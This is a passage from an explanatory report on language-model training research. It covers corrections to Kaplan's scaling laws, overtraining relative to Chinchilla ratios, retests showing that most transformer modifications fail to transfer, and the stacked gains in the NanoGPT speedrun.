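| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

(The copy should be compared with Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88. The published 0.73 already includes an adjustment for batch size.)

The biggest problem was that Kaplan's team left the embeddings and the output matrix, whose sizes depend on the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. This hardly matters in a large model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the output matrix is about 5% of a network with 48 blocks and a width of 1,600, but 89% of one with 4 blocks and a width of 128. Leaving it out divides the small network's apparent size and compute by the same factor, about 9. Because the best size grows only as the square root of compute, this puts the small network below the true line. The fitted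 line is then too steep because only its lower end has moved down.

The second problem was warm-up. Kaplan's runs all raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only 100 million tokens, so it would finish training less than a tenth of the way through the warm-up. Small models therefore did better with far more text than they would otherwise need. This made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly with compute, so most of any extra compute seemed better spent on larger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

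The third problem was the fixed batch of about half a million tokens, which would give the same small model only about 190 updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and β₂, the AdamW setting that controls how long the optimizer averages squared gradients. Their final set-up kept the learning rate constant after warm-up and still gave an exponent of 0.50. Learning-rate decay lowers the loss but hardly changes which model size is best.

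Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct, rewrote it in terms of parameters without embeddings, and used it to simulate training runs over Kaplan's range of sizes. Fitting a line to these runs gave an exponent of 0.74 with the published constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all the parameters in these models gave an exponent of 0.49, which supports Hoffmann's rule, while leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74, which supports Kaplan's.

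All these problems shrink as models grow, because the output matrix becomes a small fraction of the total and a fixed warm-up a small part of the run. Kaplan and colleagues drew their conclusion from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, many of them far smaller, and others applied it to models a hundred times larger.

### What the change was worth

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would save by switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's. They took Hoffmann's formula as true, computed the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule exactly, and found how much compute an optimally split model would need to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain is 3.7. They used the published, rounded constants, and the corrected ones give a smaller gain:

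| Training compute (FLOPs) | Gain, published constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 5.8 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 14 | 6.5 |

With either set of constants, this change is clearly scale-dependent. It gives almost no benefit at the compute budgets of Kaplan's experiments, where the two rules nearly agree, and a large benefit at those of the largest models. It does not alter the network's layers or optimizer.

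The calculation assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that nobody knows what rule many of them used. The model sizes suggest that they followed it only loosely. Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3, LaMDA, Jurassic, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG as large models from before Chinchilla. Each was at most about half the size that Kaplan's formula gives for its compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues had remarked that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is optimal because of hardware limits. Still, the five models fit the rule's general advice to spend most extra compute on larger models rather than more data. Their sizes ranged from 137 to 530 billion parameters, while four of them trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens and the fifth on 168 billion.

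A better estimate therefore starts from the models that developers built. According to the corrected formula, an optimal split would have reached the same loss with 1.6 times less compute for GPT-3, 2.0 times less for Gopher and 3.0 times less for Megatron-Turing NLG. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a similar range, 2 to 4, for the largest models.

Epoch AI also expresses the gain as 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. This looks like the same estimate in other units. If the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8 months, a factor of 2 is 8 months of progress and a factor of 4 is 16. That is a very large gain for an edit to two numbers, and larger than the measured gains from RoPE, SwiGLU, or Muon over AdamW when both are well tuned.

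### Training past the optimum

Few developers now use the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss with a fixed training compute budget. Running the model after training also takes compute, about 2 FLOPs per parameter for every token it processes. If many people will use the model, it makes sense to train a smaller one with more compute.

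Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. According to the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have about 34 billion parameters and train on 640 billion tokens. The smaller model needs 5.5 times as much training compute, an extra 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, but saves about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs on every token it processes in use. After about 11 trillion of those tokens, its total compute, including training, is lower than the larger model's. The exact numbers are uncertain because the formula comes from other data and from runs with far fewer tokens per parameter.

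Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the sizes and token counts of 257 base models (models that have only been through pretraining). The medians are all far above 20:

| Model size | Median tokens per parameter | Multiple of Hoffmann's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 6,800 | 340 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 52 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 | about 10 |
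| Mixture of experts, per active parameter | 1,640 | 82 |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because Hoffmann's ratio comes from dense models. Small models exceed the compute-optimal amount of data by the most, probably because developers build them to be cheap to run. In an extreme case from 2024, Alibaba trained Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the optimum, according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026). Even research models now train on far more data than the optimum. The Qwen team's longest test of its attention gate on dense models, in 2025, used about 2,000 tokens per parameter, and Moonshot's 2026 test of attention over layers used about 470 per active parameter.

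Some ways of using models make the best model size even smaller. A developer can have a model answer the same question many times and keep the best answer, which multiplies the compute needed to use it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes this compute in the budget and finds that the best model is then smaller and trained on far more text than under Hoffmann's ratio.

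Training smaller models on more data than is compute-optimal complicates any measure of progress based on training compute. Llama 3 8B looks 5.5 times less efficient than a compute-optimal model, although its developers chose the split between parameters and data deliberately and probably saved money over the model's lifetime. In a comparison of loss at equal training FLOPs, the move from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's appears as progress and the later move to smaller models as a step backwards.

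Compute-optimal data scaling also changes which other edits are worth making. Huang and colleagues tested latent feedback, which adds a transformed copy of the model's final state for each token to the input for the next one. The training edit is a few lines long. It requires an extra pass through the network on most updates, which raises training compute per token by 20–27%, but generating each token takes about as much compute as before. They compared latent feedback with an ordinary transformer of the same size that used the extra compute for more passes through the same text.

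With a budget of two ordinary passes, latent feedback needed 8% more compute than an ordinary transformer to reach the same loss at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, but 44–48% less at 400. For a single pass, the break-even point was about 75 tokens per parameter, so a researcher who tested the idea at Hoffmann's ratio of 20 would have rejected it. The saving also depends on keeping the model small. When Huang and colleagues enlarged the ordinary transformer until it took as much compute to train as latent feedback, their fitted formula predicted that its loss would be 0.006 to 0.012 lower.

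The supply of text limits how far developers can raise the ratio of tokens to parameters. The median ratio for models with 10 billion parameters or fewer is 1,040 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 104 trillion tokens. Developers already repeat their best text several times, and each repeat helps less than the one before. For a model with 134 million parameters, Huang and colleagues estimated that training four times on the same text is worth as much as training once on 3.0 to 3.9 times as much distinct text, depending on how much text there is per parameter.

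## Why do most proposed transformer modifications fail to transfer?

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the transformer since 2017, usually in papers that report a gain, but developers have adopted few of them. Pre-norm, rotary embeddings and gated layers are among the exceptions. A modification transfers if it also helps outside the experiments in its original paper, whether in other code, on other tasks or at other model sizes.

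### The 2021 retest

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt many of these changes in the codebase Google used for its T5 models. The base model had 223 million parameters, with 12 blocks for the input and 12 for the output. It already used pre-norm and T5's relative position encoding, so each change had to improve on a design better than the 2017 original.

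The researchers tested 51 variants. Some replaced the activation function or the normalization, made the network deeper and narrower, or shared parameters between blocks. Others compressed the token embeddings or changed the final softmax. The larger redesigns replaced attention with convolutions, applied one block repeatedly (the Universal Transformer), or added experts or a large table of learned vectors (product key memory). All but a few variants roughly matched the baseline in either parameters or FLOPs. One exception was the Universal Transformer, which used about four times as many FLOPs. Nearly all the other settings stayed the same.

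The team pretrained each model on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, summarization and question answering. They also trained a separate copy to translate English into German. To measure how much results varied by chance, they ran the first eighth of pretraining five times for each variant. The baseline's loss at that point was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

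| Variant | Parameters (millions) | Steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 |
| SwiGLU | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.0 |
| RMSNorm | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.5 |
| Switch Transformer (experts) | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.4 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.8 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.7 |
| ReZero | 223 | 3.51 | 1.939 | 61.7 |
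| Dynamic convolution | 257 | 2.65 | 2.047 | 58.3 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.1 |

Only 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and only 10 beat it by more than 0.015, three times the standard deviation. Those ten were five kinds of gated layer, RMSNorm, two kinds of mixture of experts, product key memory, and mixture of softmaxes, which averages several output distributions.

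Narang and colleagues concluded that most of the helpful changes were minor, added parameters or computation, or originated in the same codebase. Gated layers, RMSNorm and mixture of experts have since become standard. Mixture of softmaxes and product key memory haven't, and speed is a likely reason. Mixture of softmaxes slowed training by more than a third, and product key memory ran at a fourteenth of the baseline's speed, which Narang and colleagues attributed partly to an inefficient implementation.

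### Did the retest treat the modifications fairly?

Narang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the modifications failed because their own code was too unusual, since a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper had written it and other teams had reached state-of-the-art results with it. They also asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the new versions for mistakes, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct. They settled on the explanation that modifications often don't transfer between implementations and tasks, but this mostly restates the result.

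Little evidence supports the explanation that changes from the same codebase did better because of hidden details in the code. Mixture of experts came from this codebase and later worked in many others. The Synthesizer, also from this codebase, replaces the query-key scores with other learned attention patterns. Its versions without ordinary attention had losses of 1.96 to 2.01, far worse than the baseline. Two versions that added the patterns to ordinary attention beat the baseline, but only by 0.010, and they had 9% and 31% more parameters.

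A more serious objection is that the team didn't retune the hyperparameters for each modification. They deliberately kept them fixed, arguing that a useful improvement shouldn't depend much on hyperparameters, and that if tuning were the problem, at least a few modifications would have happened to work well with the fixed ones. They also tried tuning the Universal Transformer, whose loss after 65,536 updates was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Only two of 25 other configurations did better than 2.40, and the best reached 2.265, which was still worse than the baseline.

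Narang and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard such models are to tune. But the best configuration closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline, though partly by making the model slightly larger and cutting the repeated steps from 16 to 2. A modification that started only 0.03 behind could have overtaken the baseline with much smaller adjustments. Fixed settings also hide some benefits completely. Pre-norm's advantage on BERT, for example, came partly from a learning rate three times as high, which the older design couldn't use. The retest is therefore good evidence that few of these changes improve a model when a developer adds them without adjusting other settings, but weaker evidence that they are useless.

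### Weak baselines

Comparisons in the original papers are more often biased toward the new method, because researchers adjust it throughout its development and often compare it with a baseline whose settings come from someone else's work.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, measured this effect on recurrent networks in the year the transformer appeared. Several new designs had reported better results than the LSTM. One was the recurrent highway network, which processes each token in several steps. Another was the NAS cell, which an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of parameters and let a program search for the best learning rate, layer sizes and regularization (settings that limit memorization). These are the results on Penn Treebank, a small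 standard test:

| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 (24 million) |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 (24 million) |
| NAS cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 (24 million) |

The LSTM went from last place to first. With only 10 million parameters, it reached 59.6, better than the 62.4 published for a NAS cell with 54 million. Melis and colleagues estimated that a difference of 1.0 was too large to be luck, so the LSTM's lead on this test was probably real. On a third data set, made of Wikipedia text split into characters, the LSTM and the highway network were level. Melis and colleagues think the LSTM gained most because the researchers behind the newer designs had already tuned them more thoroughly.

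A baseline can also be weak because its training isn't finished. Suppose a new method makes each update take 20% less time, and both it and the baseline are set to run for 100,000 updates. When the new method finishes, the baseline has done only 80,000. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the baseline is still training at 20% of its peak rate, and models usually improve a lot in the last part of the decay. Comparing the two models then makes the new method look better than it is. A fair comparison would use an 80,000-update schedule for the baseline, so that both runs finish at the same time.

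*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) found this mistake in several papers on efficient training. The study retested six methods on BERT and T5 models with fixed budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on one chip, and every run completed its learning-rate decay within its budget. With 24 hours, none of the methods improved performance on the language tasks, including two optimizers that their developers had presented as faster than AdamW.

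The best of the six was layer stacking, which trains a shallow model, then copies its layers to make a deeper one. On T5, it scored 38.9 after 6 hours, compared with the baseline's 34.2. After 24 hours it still scored 38.9, but the baseline had reached 39.5. A team that could run only the 6-hour test would have reported a large gain.

Two other methods use computation to choose which examples to train on. Kaddour and colleagues repeated the test without counting this computation, to see whether it had offset a benefit. The better of the two methods then had a slightly lower loss than the baseline, 2.19 compared with 2.21, but a lower score on the language tasks.

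### The best of twenty useless changes

Even a well-tuned baseline doesn't protect researchers from luck. Suppose a team tests twenty changes that do nothing at all. Every model has a true loss of 1.838, and the random seed moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 0.005, the value that Narang and colleagues measured early in training. If the results follow a normal distribution and the team knows the baseline's average exactly, they will typically look like this:

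| Rank among the twenty | Final loss | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.829 | 0.009 |
| 2nd | 1.831 | 0.007 |
| 3rd | 1.832 | 0.006 |
| 10th | 1.838 | 0.000 |
| 20th | 1.847 | −0.009 |

A useless change has a 5% chance of appearing to gain at least 0.008. If a team tests twenty such changes, the chance that at least one appears to gain that much is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the team publishes only the winner, readers see a result that looks statistically significant. When another team tests it with a new seed, the expected gain is zero. The same thing happens if twenty teams test one change each and only those that see a gain publish.

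The team can guard against this by dividing the 5% by twenty, which raises the required gain to 0.014. But a modification that really lowers the loss by 0.010 would then pass only about one time in five. Averaging four runs of each model halves the noise and raises that chance to almost nine in ten, but it needs 80 training runs instead of 20.

The noise is often greater than in this example. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a standard deviation of 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters, and about the same when only the starting values or only the order of the data changed. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the figure Kaplan and colleagues gave for the effect of the seed, the best of twenty useless changes would seem to lower the loss by 0.037, almost as much as the 0.041 gain reported in SwiGLU's original paper.

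Benchmark scores are even noisier. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size for university experiments, the starting values and data order alone can move accuracy by 2–4%. In the 2021 retest, the baseline seems to have been unlucky on SuperGLUE. Of the 51 variants, 28 scored higher than the baseline, including 12 with worse loss. Two deeper and two shallower versions of the model also beat it, by 1.9 to 4.8 points. The original 12 blocks are unlikely to be the worst depth, so the baseline's low score probably inflates some of the SuperGLUE gains in the first table.

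Using the same random seed for both models doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a model with some attention terms removed shared 140 parameter arrays with the original, but 53 of them started with different values because the program drew its random numbers in a different order. At first, removing the terms seemed to change the model's gain from a different treatment of its data by −0.69. After the researchers copied the starting values across, the estimate was +0.07, with an uncertainty range that included zero. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports that the seed in its main comparison had given the new design one of its best results and the alternative one of its worst.

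Repeating runs is the obvious remedy, but it is too expensive for large models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests instead measuring how much the score varies across the last few saved versions of the model from a single run.

### Changes that depend on other changes

A modification can also fail because the new model already has something that does the same job, or lacks something it needs. Narang and colleagues repeated their whole comparison with a different baseline, which used learned absolute positions instead of T5's relative encoding. This changed the size of several gains:

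| Change | Gain in loss with relative positions | Gain in loss with learned positions |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.053 | 0.019 |
| RMSNorm | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Same embeddings for the output stack's input and final layer | 0.011 | −0.006 |

SwiGLU helped either way, while sharing the embeddings went from a small gain to a small loss. Some of these shifts could be noise, but the drop for mixture of experts is probably too large to be noise.

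New components can also need new training settings. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, compares its design with OLMo 2 using the same data and matching settings. Training with these settings was stable for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but they caused several loss spikes in the Apertus version during warm-up.

### Changes that depend on scale

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, extended the Google retest to different sizes. They trained over 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, to compare the standard transformer with a range of other designs. These are the losses for five of the designs:

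| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Transformer with gated layers | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The standard transformer has 16 million parameters at the tiny size and 2.9 billion at XL. The Evolved Transformer, the product of another automated search, is slightly ahead at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest. Lightweight convolution, which mixes only neighbouring tokens, starts close to the transformer but hardly improves between the last two sizes. The Performer approximates attention so that computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, and it gains little from extra size. The standard transformer's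 loss improves faster with additional FLOPs than any other design's, although it isn't the best at every size.

Gated layers also seem to lose their whole advantage at the largest size. This is partly because the tiny gated model had 26 million parameters and the tiny standard one had 16 million, while the XL models were about equal in size. The XL gated model also scored higher than the standard one on SuperGLUE, 82.9 to 81.5. Tay and colleagues used the same optimizer and type of learning-rate schedule throughout. Since the best learning rate usually changes with a model's size and design, some of the failures at large sizes may come from bad settings.

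Most researchers can afford to test an idea only on small models, where a change like the Evolved Transformer looks harmless or even helpful. Tay and colleagues suggest that the risk of such a change doing worse in larger models may explain why the best models of the time still used fairly plain transformers.

### The pattern in 2026

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer ideas. Their baseline already had rotary embeddings, grouped-query attention, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. They tested 19 changes or combinations of changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each version on 23 billion tokens with identical settings and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline averaged 48.3, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

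Six of the 19 changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, seven were not clearly different from it, and six were worse. Two of the gains remained significant after correcting for the number of changes tested. One was HybridNorm, which uses pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feed-forward layer. It diverged with all three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The other was Softpick, a one-line edit that subtracts the average weight from each attention weight and sets negative results to zero.

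| Change | Points against baseline, 1.2 billion | Points against baseline, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | diverged |
| Query-key normalization | +0.53 | +1.40 |
| Normalization before and after each layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
| Squared ReLU | +0.49 | +0.94 |
| Hyper-connections (simplified) | −2.03 | diverged |
| Attention over earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |

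The 2021 pattern holds, since 13 of the 19 changes gave no clear gain or did harm. But the strict correction probably rejects some real improvements. Six changes scored at least two standard deviations above the baseline, whereas luck would have lifted only about one that far if all 19 had been useless. Seven of the promising changes finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven also beat the baseline there, by at least 0.9 points. These comparisons share one baseline run, so a bad seed in that run could have made all seven changes look better, but it would have had to be much worse than any seed seen at the smaller size.

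The two failures at the bottom of the table conflict with the gains that DeepSeek and Moonshot measured. The retested version of hyper-connections leaves out the matrix that mixes the streams, which produced most of the benefit in DeepSeek's preliminary test. For attention over earlier layers, Zhao and colleagues divided the scores by the square root of the model's width, about 45, while Moonshot's formula doesn't. Dividing the scores makes the weights more equal, which may have made it harder for the model to favour useful layers. The change raised the loss by 0.33 in the retest, whereas Moonshot saw it fall by about 0.02 at five sizes. A gap that large points to the implementation or settings rather than the idea, and one or two lines of code may be enough to make a retest go wrong.

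Short training runs can hide real gains too. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers add to each token's vector a learned weighted sum of the vectors for that token and the three before it:

h'ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Canon layers let nearby tokens exchange information without attention and add at most 0.15% to the parameters. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the gain was usually too small to distinguish from noise. Allen-Zhu (2026) repeated the comparison in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, using 1 to 2 trillion tokens, up to 8 billion parameters and a tuned learning rate for both designs. The model with Canon layers, which also applied rotary embeddings to only a quarter of each head, had the higher average score in all eight matched pairs. At 8 billion parameters, it reached the same MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens, a gain of about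 1.4 times, though each update took 2–3% longer.

The same experiments show one change making another unnecessary. Gated DeltaNet, a design that replaces attention with a fixed-size memory, updates that memory with a more elaborate rule than gated linear attention does. Without Canon layers, it outperformed gated linear attention at every size, but its lead nearly vanished once both designs had them. Allen-Zhu suggests that the elaborate rule had mainly been helping neighbouring tokens exchange information.

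Few teams can afford tests of this kind. Each run at 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000, so even Allen-Zhu spent the budget on trying different learning rates instead of repeating runs with new seeds.

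## What happens when many small changes are stacked in public speedruns?

Most tests of transformer modifications add one change at a time to a fixed baseline. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, each entrant begins with the current record's code and tries to make it faster, so the gains build on each other. The record goes to the entrant who takes the least time, on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 nats or lower on a fixed sample of web text.

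The target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. That run took 45 minutes in May 2024. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) publishes the rules and the code for each record. By October 2025, the 41st record had cut the time to 2 minutes and 21 seconds. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a time of 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9 seconds and about 400 times faster than Karpathy's run.

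Entrants may change the batch size or the sequence length, but the model must read the same stream of tokens, so the contest measures almost nothing about the effect of better data. In January 2025 one entrant used a better tokenizer, which nearly halved the vocabulary without shortening the text each token covers. The run took 2.77 minutes when the record was 2.99, but it isn't an official record because it broke the rule about tokens.

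Entrants must also submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target. Jordan waived this test for changes to systems software, which shouldn't affect what the model learns. Later tests showed that at least two such records, and probably four, averaged 3.281. Jordan thought the most likely cause was a change he had made to constants used for 8-bit numbers when he re-timed an earlier record. He let the four records stand.

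### Seven records

The repository doesn't count edited lines, so the lengths below are rough estimates for the central edit in each record.

| Change | Length of edit | Time before | Time after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings, tuned learning rate | About 20 lines | 45 min | 31.4 min | 30% |
| Muon | About 30 lines | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 21% |
| Query-key normalization, squared ReLU, zero starting values, padded embeddings | Under 10 lines | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 32% |
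| New version of PyTorch | A version number | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | 8% |
| FlexAttention with longer sequences | A few dozen lines | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 30% |
| Lower cap on output scores | One number | 214 s | 204 s | 5% |
| Learned vectors for pairs of tokens | A few dozen lines | 104.9 s | 99.3 s | 5% |

Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes each update, made training 1.26 times as fast when it was first used in the speedrun. Later tests against a well-tuned AdamW support a similar speedup, between 1.1 and 1.3 times.

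The third record in the table combines four edits, including the three described here. Squared ReLU replaces the feed-forward layer's activation function with its square. Initializing the last matrix of each layer to zero makes the layers add nothing to the residual path at the start of training. Padding rounds the size of the embedding table up to a number that the chips process efficiently. Nobody published a separate time for each edit, so their individual contributions are unknown.

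FlexAttention is a PyTorch tool that turns a short description of an attention pattern into fast code for the chip. The entrant used it to lengthen sequences from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000. As with FlashAttention, the edit was short because other programmers had already written the difficult part.

The cap on output scores is a good example of a change that costs nothing to write. Before the softmax, the model squeezes each score so that it can't exceed a fixed limit:

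```
logits = 15 * torch.tanh(logits / 15)    # both numbers were 30
```

With a cap of 30, a score of 20 becomes 17.5. With a cap of 15, it becomes 13.1, so the model can't assign as much probability to a single token. Lowering the cap from 30 to 15 saved 10 seconds.

Gains soon became smaller. Brunborg lists 74 records that cut training time from 214 seconds in January 2025 to 68 seconds, and half of them cut it by 1% or less. Allowing for changes in the timing rules, the 74 records together made training about 3.3 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the ten largest account for about 40% of that gain, and the other 64 account for the rest.

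### Which kinds of change gave the most?

The first 41 records multiply to a factor of about 20, after an adjustment for the same timing changes. Assigning each record to a category by its main change gives this rough split:

| Category | Speed-up | Share of gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3.9 | 46% |
| Optimizer, batch size and schedule | 1.5 | 13% |
| Rotary embeddings and learning rate (one record) | 1.4 | 12% |
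| Numerical precision | 1.1 | 4% |
| FlexAttention (one record) | 1.4 | 12% |
| Other systems software | 1.4 | 12% |

Many records combine several changes, so another person might categorize some of them differently. But architecture leads by a wide margin, mostly through extra paths that carry information past layers and extra embeddings that feed into attention. Gundlach, who led the 2025 study of algorithmic progress, found the same in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which used the AI model Claude to assign each record one category.

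*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by each of 16 changes from 2025. The ten machine-learning changes saved about 19 seconds in total, and the six engineering changes saved about 9. The largest machine-learning savings came from varying the attention window and the batch size during training, which saved 4 seconds each. The largest engineering saving was 3 seconds, from a new version of FlashAttention.

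Token counts give another way to divide the gain. Karpathy's baseline needed 10 billion training tokens to reach the target, and the October 2025 version needed 0.73 billion. Training was about 19 times faster overall, with a factor of 14 from learning more per token and 1.4 from processing tokens faster. The software and precision records in the table multiply to 2.4, well above 1.4, probably because some architecture changes reduced the number of tokens needed but made each one slower to process. The longer sequences that came with FlexAttention may also have helped the model learn more per token.

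Gundlach puts the gain from everything that doesn't reduce FLOPs even lower, at about 1.1 over the whole contest, based on AI-generated estimates of the FLOP counts. Gundlach also points out that the 2024 baseline was already well optimized, with FlashAttention and compiled code, which left less for systems work to improve. An entrant starting with 2019 software would have gained more from systems work.

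Changes to numerical precision became more important after these 41 records. One later record cut the time from 73.8 to 67.8 seconds, mainly by moving more of the matrix multiplications to 8-bit numbers and shrinking the queries and keys from 128 components to 96.

### A lookup table in place of training

The two latest records saved far more time than the ones before them. The first reduced the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds with several changes, including a table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. The second, by Brunborg, reduced it to 6.7 seconds.

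The machine's CPUs are mostly idle while the H100 chips train the model, so Brunborg uses them to build a table of which tokens followed each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The table covers 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the October 2025 version trained on.

The hints work best on text that appears several times on the web. On some test passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary material, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

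The target is an average, so a very low loss on some tokens allows a higher loss on the rest. If the hints bring a tenth of the tokens down to 0.1 nats, the other nine tenths can average 3.63 and the overall loss will still meet the target of 3.28. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so training can stop much earlier when those tokens only need to reach 3.63.

This does improve predictions of the test text, and the rules define success as assigning that text a high enough probability. But it is little evidence of whether the network itself learns faster. The same table would probably help a large model less, because a large model trains on its whole collection of text, whereas this small one trains on a tiny part of its collection and looks up the rest. The record also depends on a large data structure and fast code to build it, so it is a poor example of a short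 code change.

The recorded times also exclude some of the time a user has to wait. In the October 2025 version, compiling the program adds about 7 minutes the first time it runs, three times as long as the training itself, so someone training a single small model would gain little from the last few seconds entrants saved.

### Did the changes help larger models?

The contest has a second track for a model with 350 million parameters and a target loss of 2.92. Karpathy's baseline took 5.8 hours. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the code from the small track and reached the target in 29.3 minutes, 12 times faster. Training on the small track was then 15 times faster than its own baseline, so about 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale carried over to the larger model.

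An earlier experiment used a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the full GPT-2. Jordan trained it with the code from 18 October 2024 until it matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage. This cost $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. By then, the small model had become about 3.5 times faster to train. The first figure compares cost at equal benchmark performance and the second compares time at equal loss, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that more than half of the gain remained when the model was twelve times larger.

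Gundlach also found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly larger for the smaller model. None of the speedrun's changes clearly became more valuable with scale, unlike the switch to compute-optimal data scaling. Gundlach treats the baseline as 2019 technology and estimates that changes to the algorithm cut the FLOPs needed by a factor of about 1.6 per year, with data and model size held constant.

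Some edits may work only at one model size. An entrant who tries hundreds of settings for a model with 124 million parameters may find a learning rate or a cap on output scores that suits only that model. Jordan acknowledges in *Modded-NanoGPT* that some methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that restrict the network, such as the cap. Muon is the clearest example of an edit that does scale, since developers now use it to train models with more than a trillion parameters.

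These comparisons all measure the combined changes, so they can't show which individual changes still helped. The speedrun's models are also far too small for mixture of experts or careful communication between thousands of chips to be important. The speedrun is better for finding changes to test at larger scale than for estimating how much they will help there.

### Nanochat and the 600-fold fall in cost

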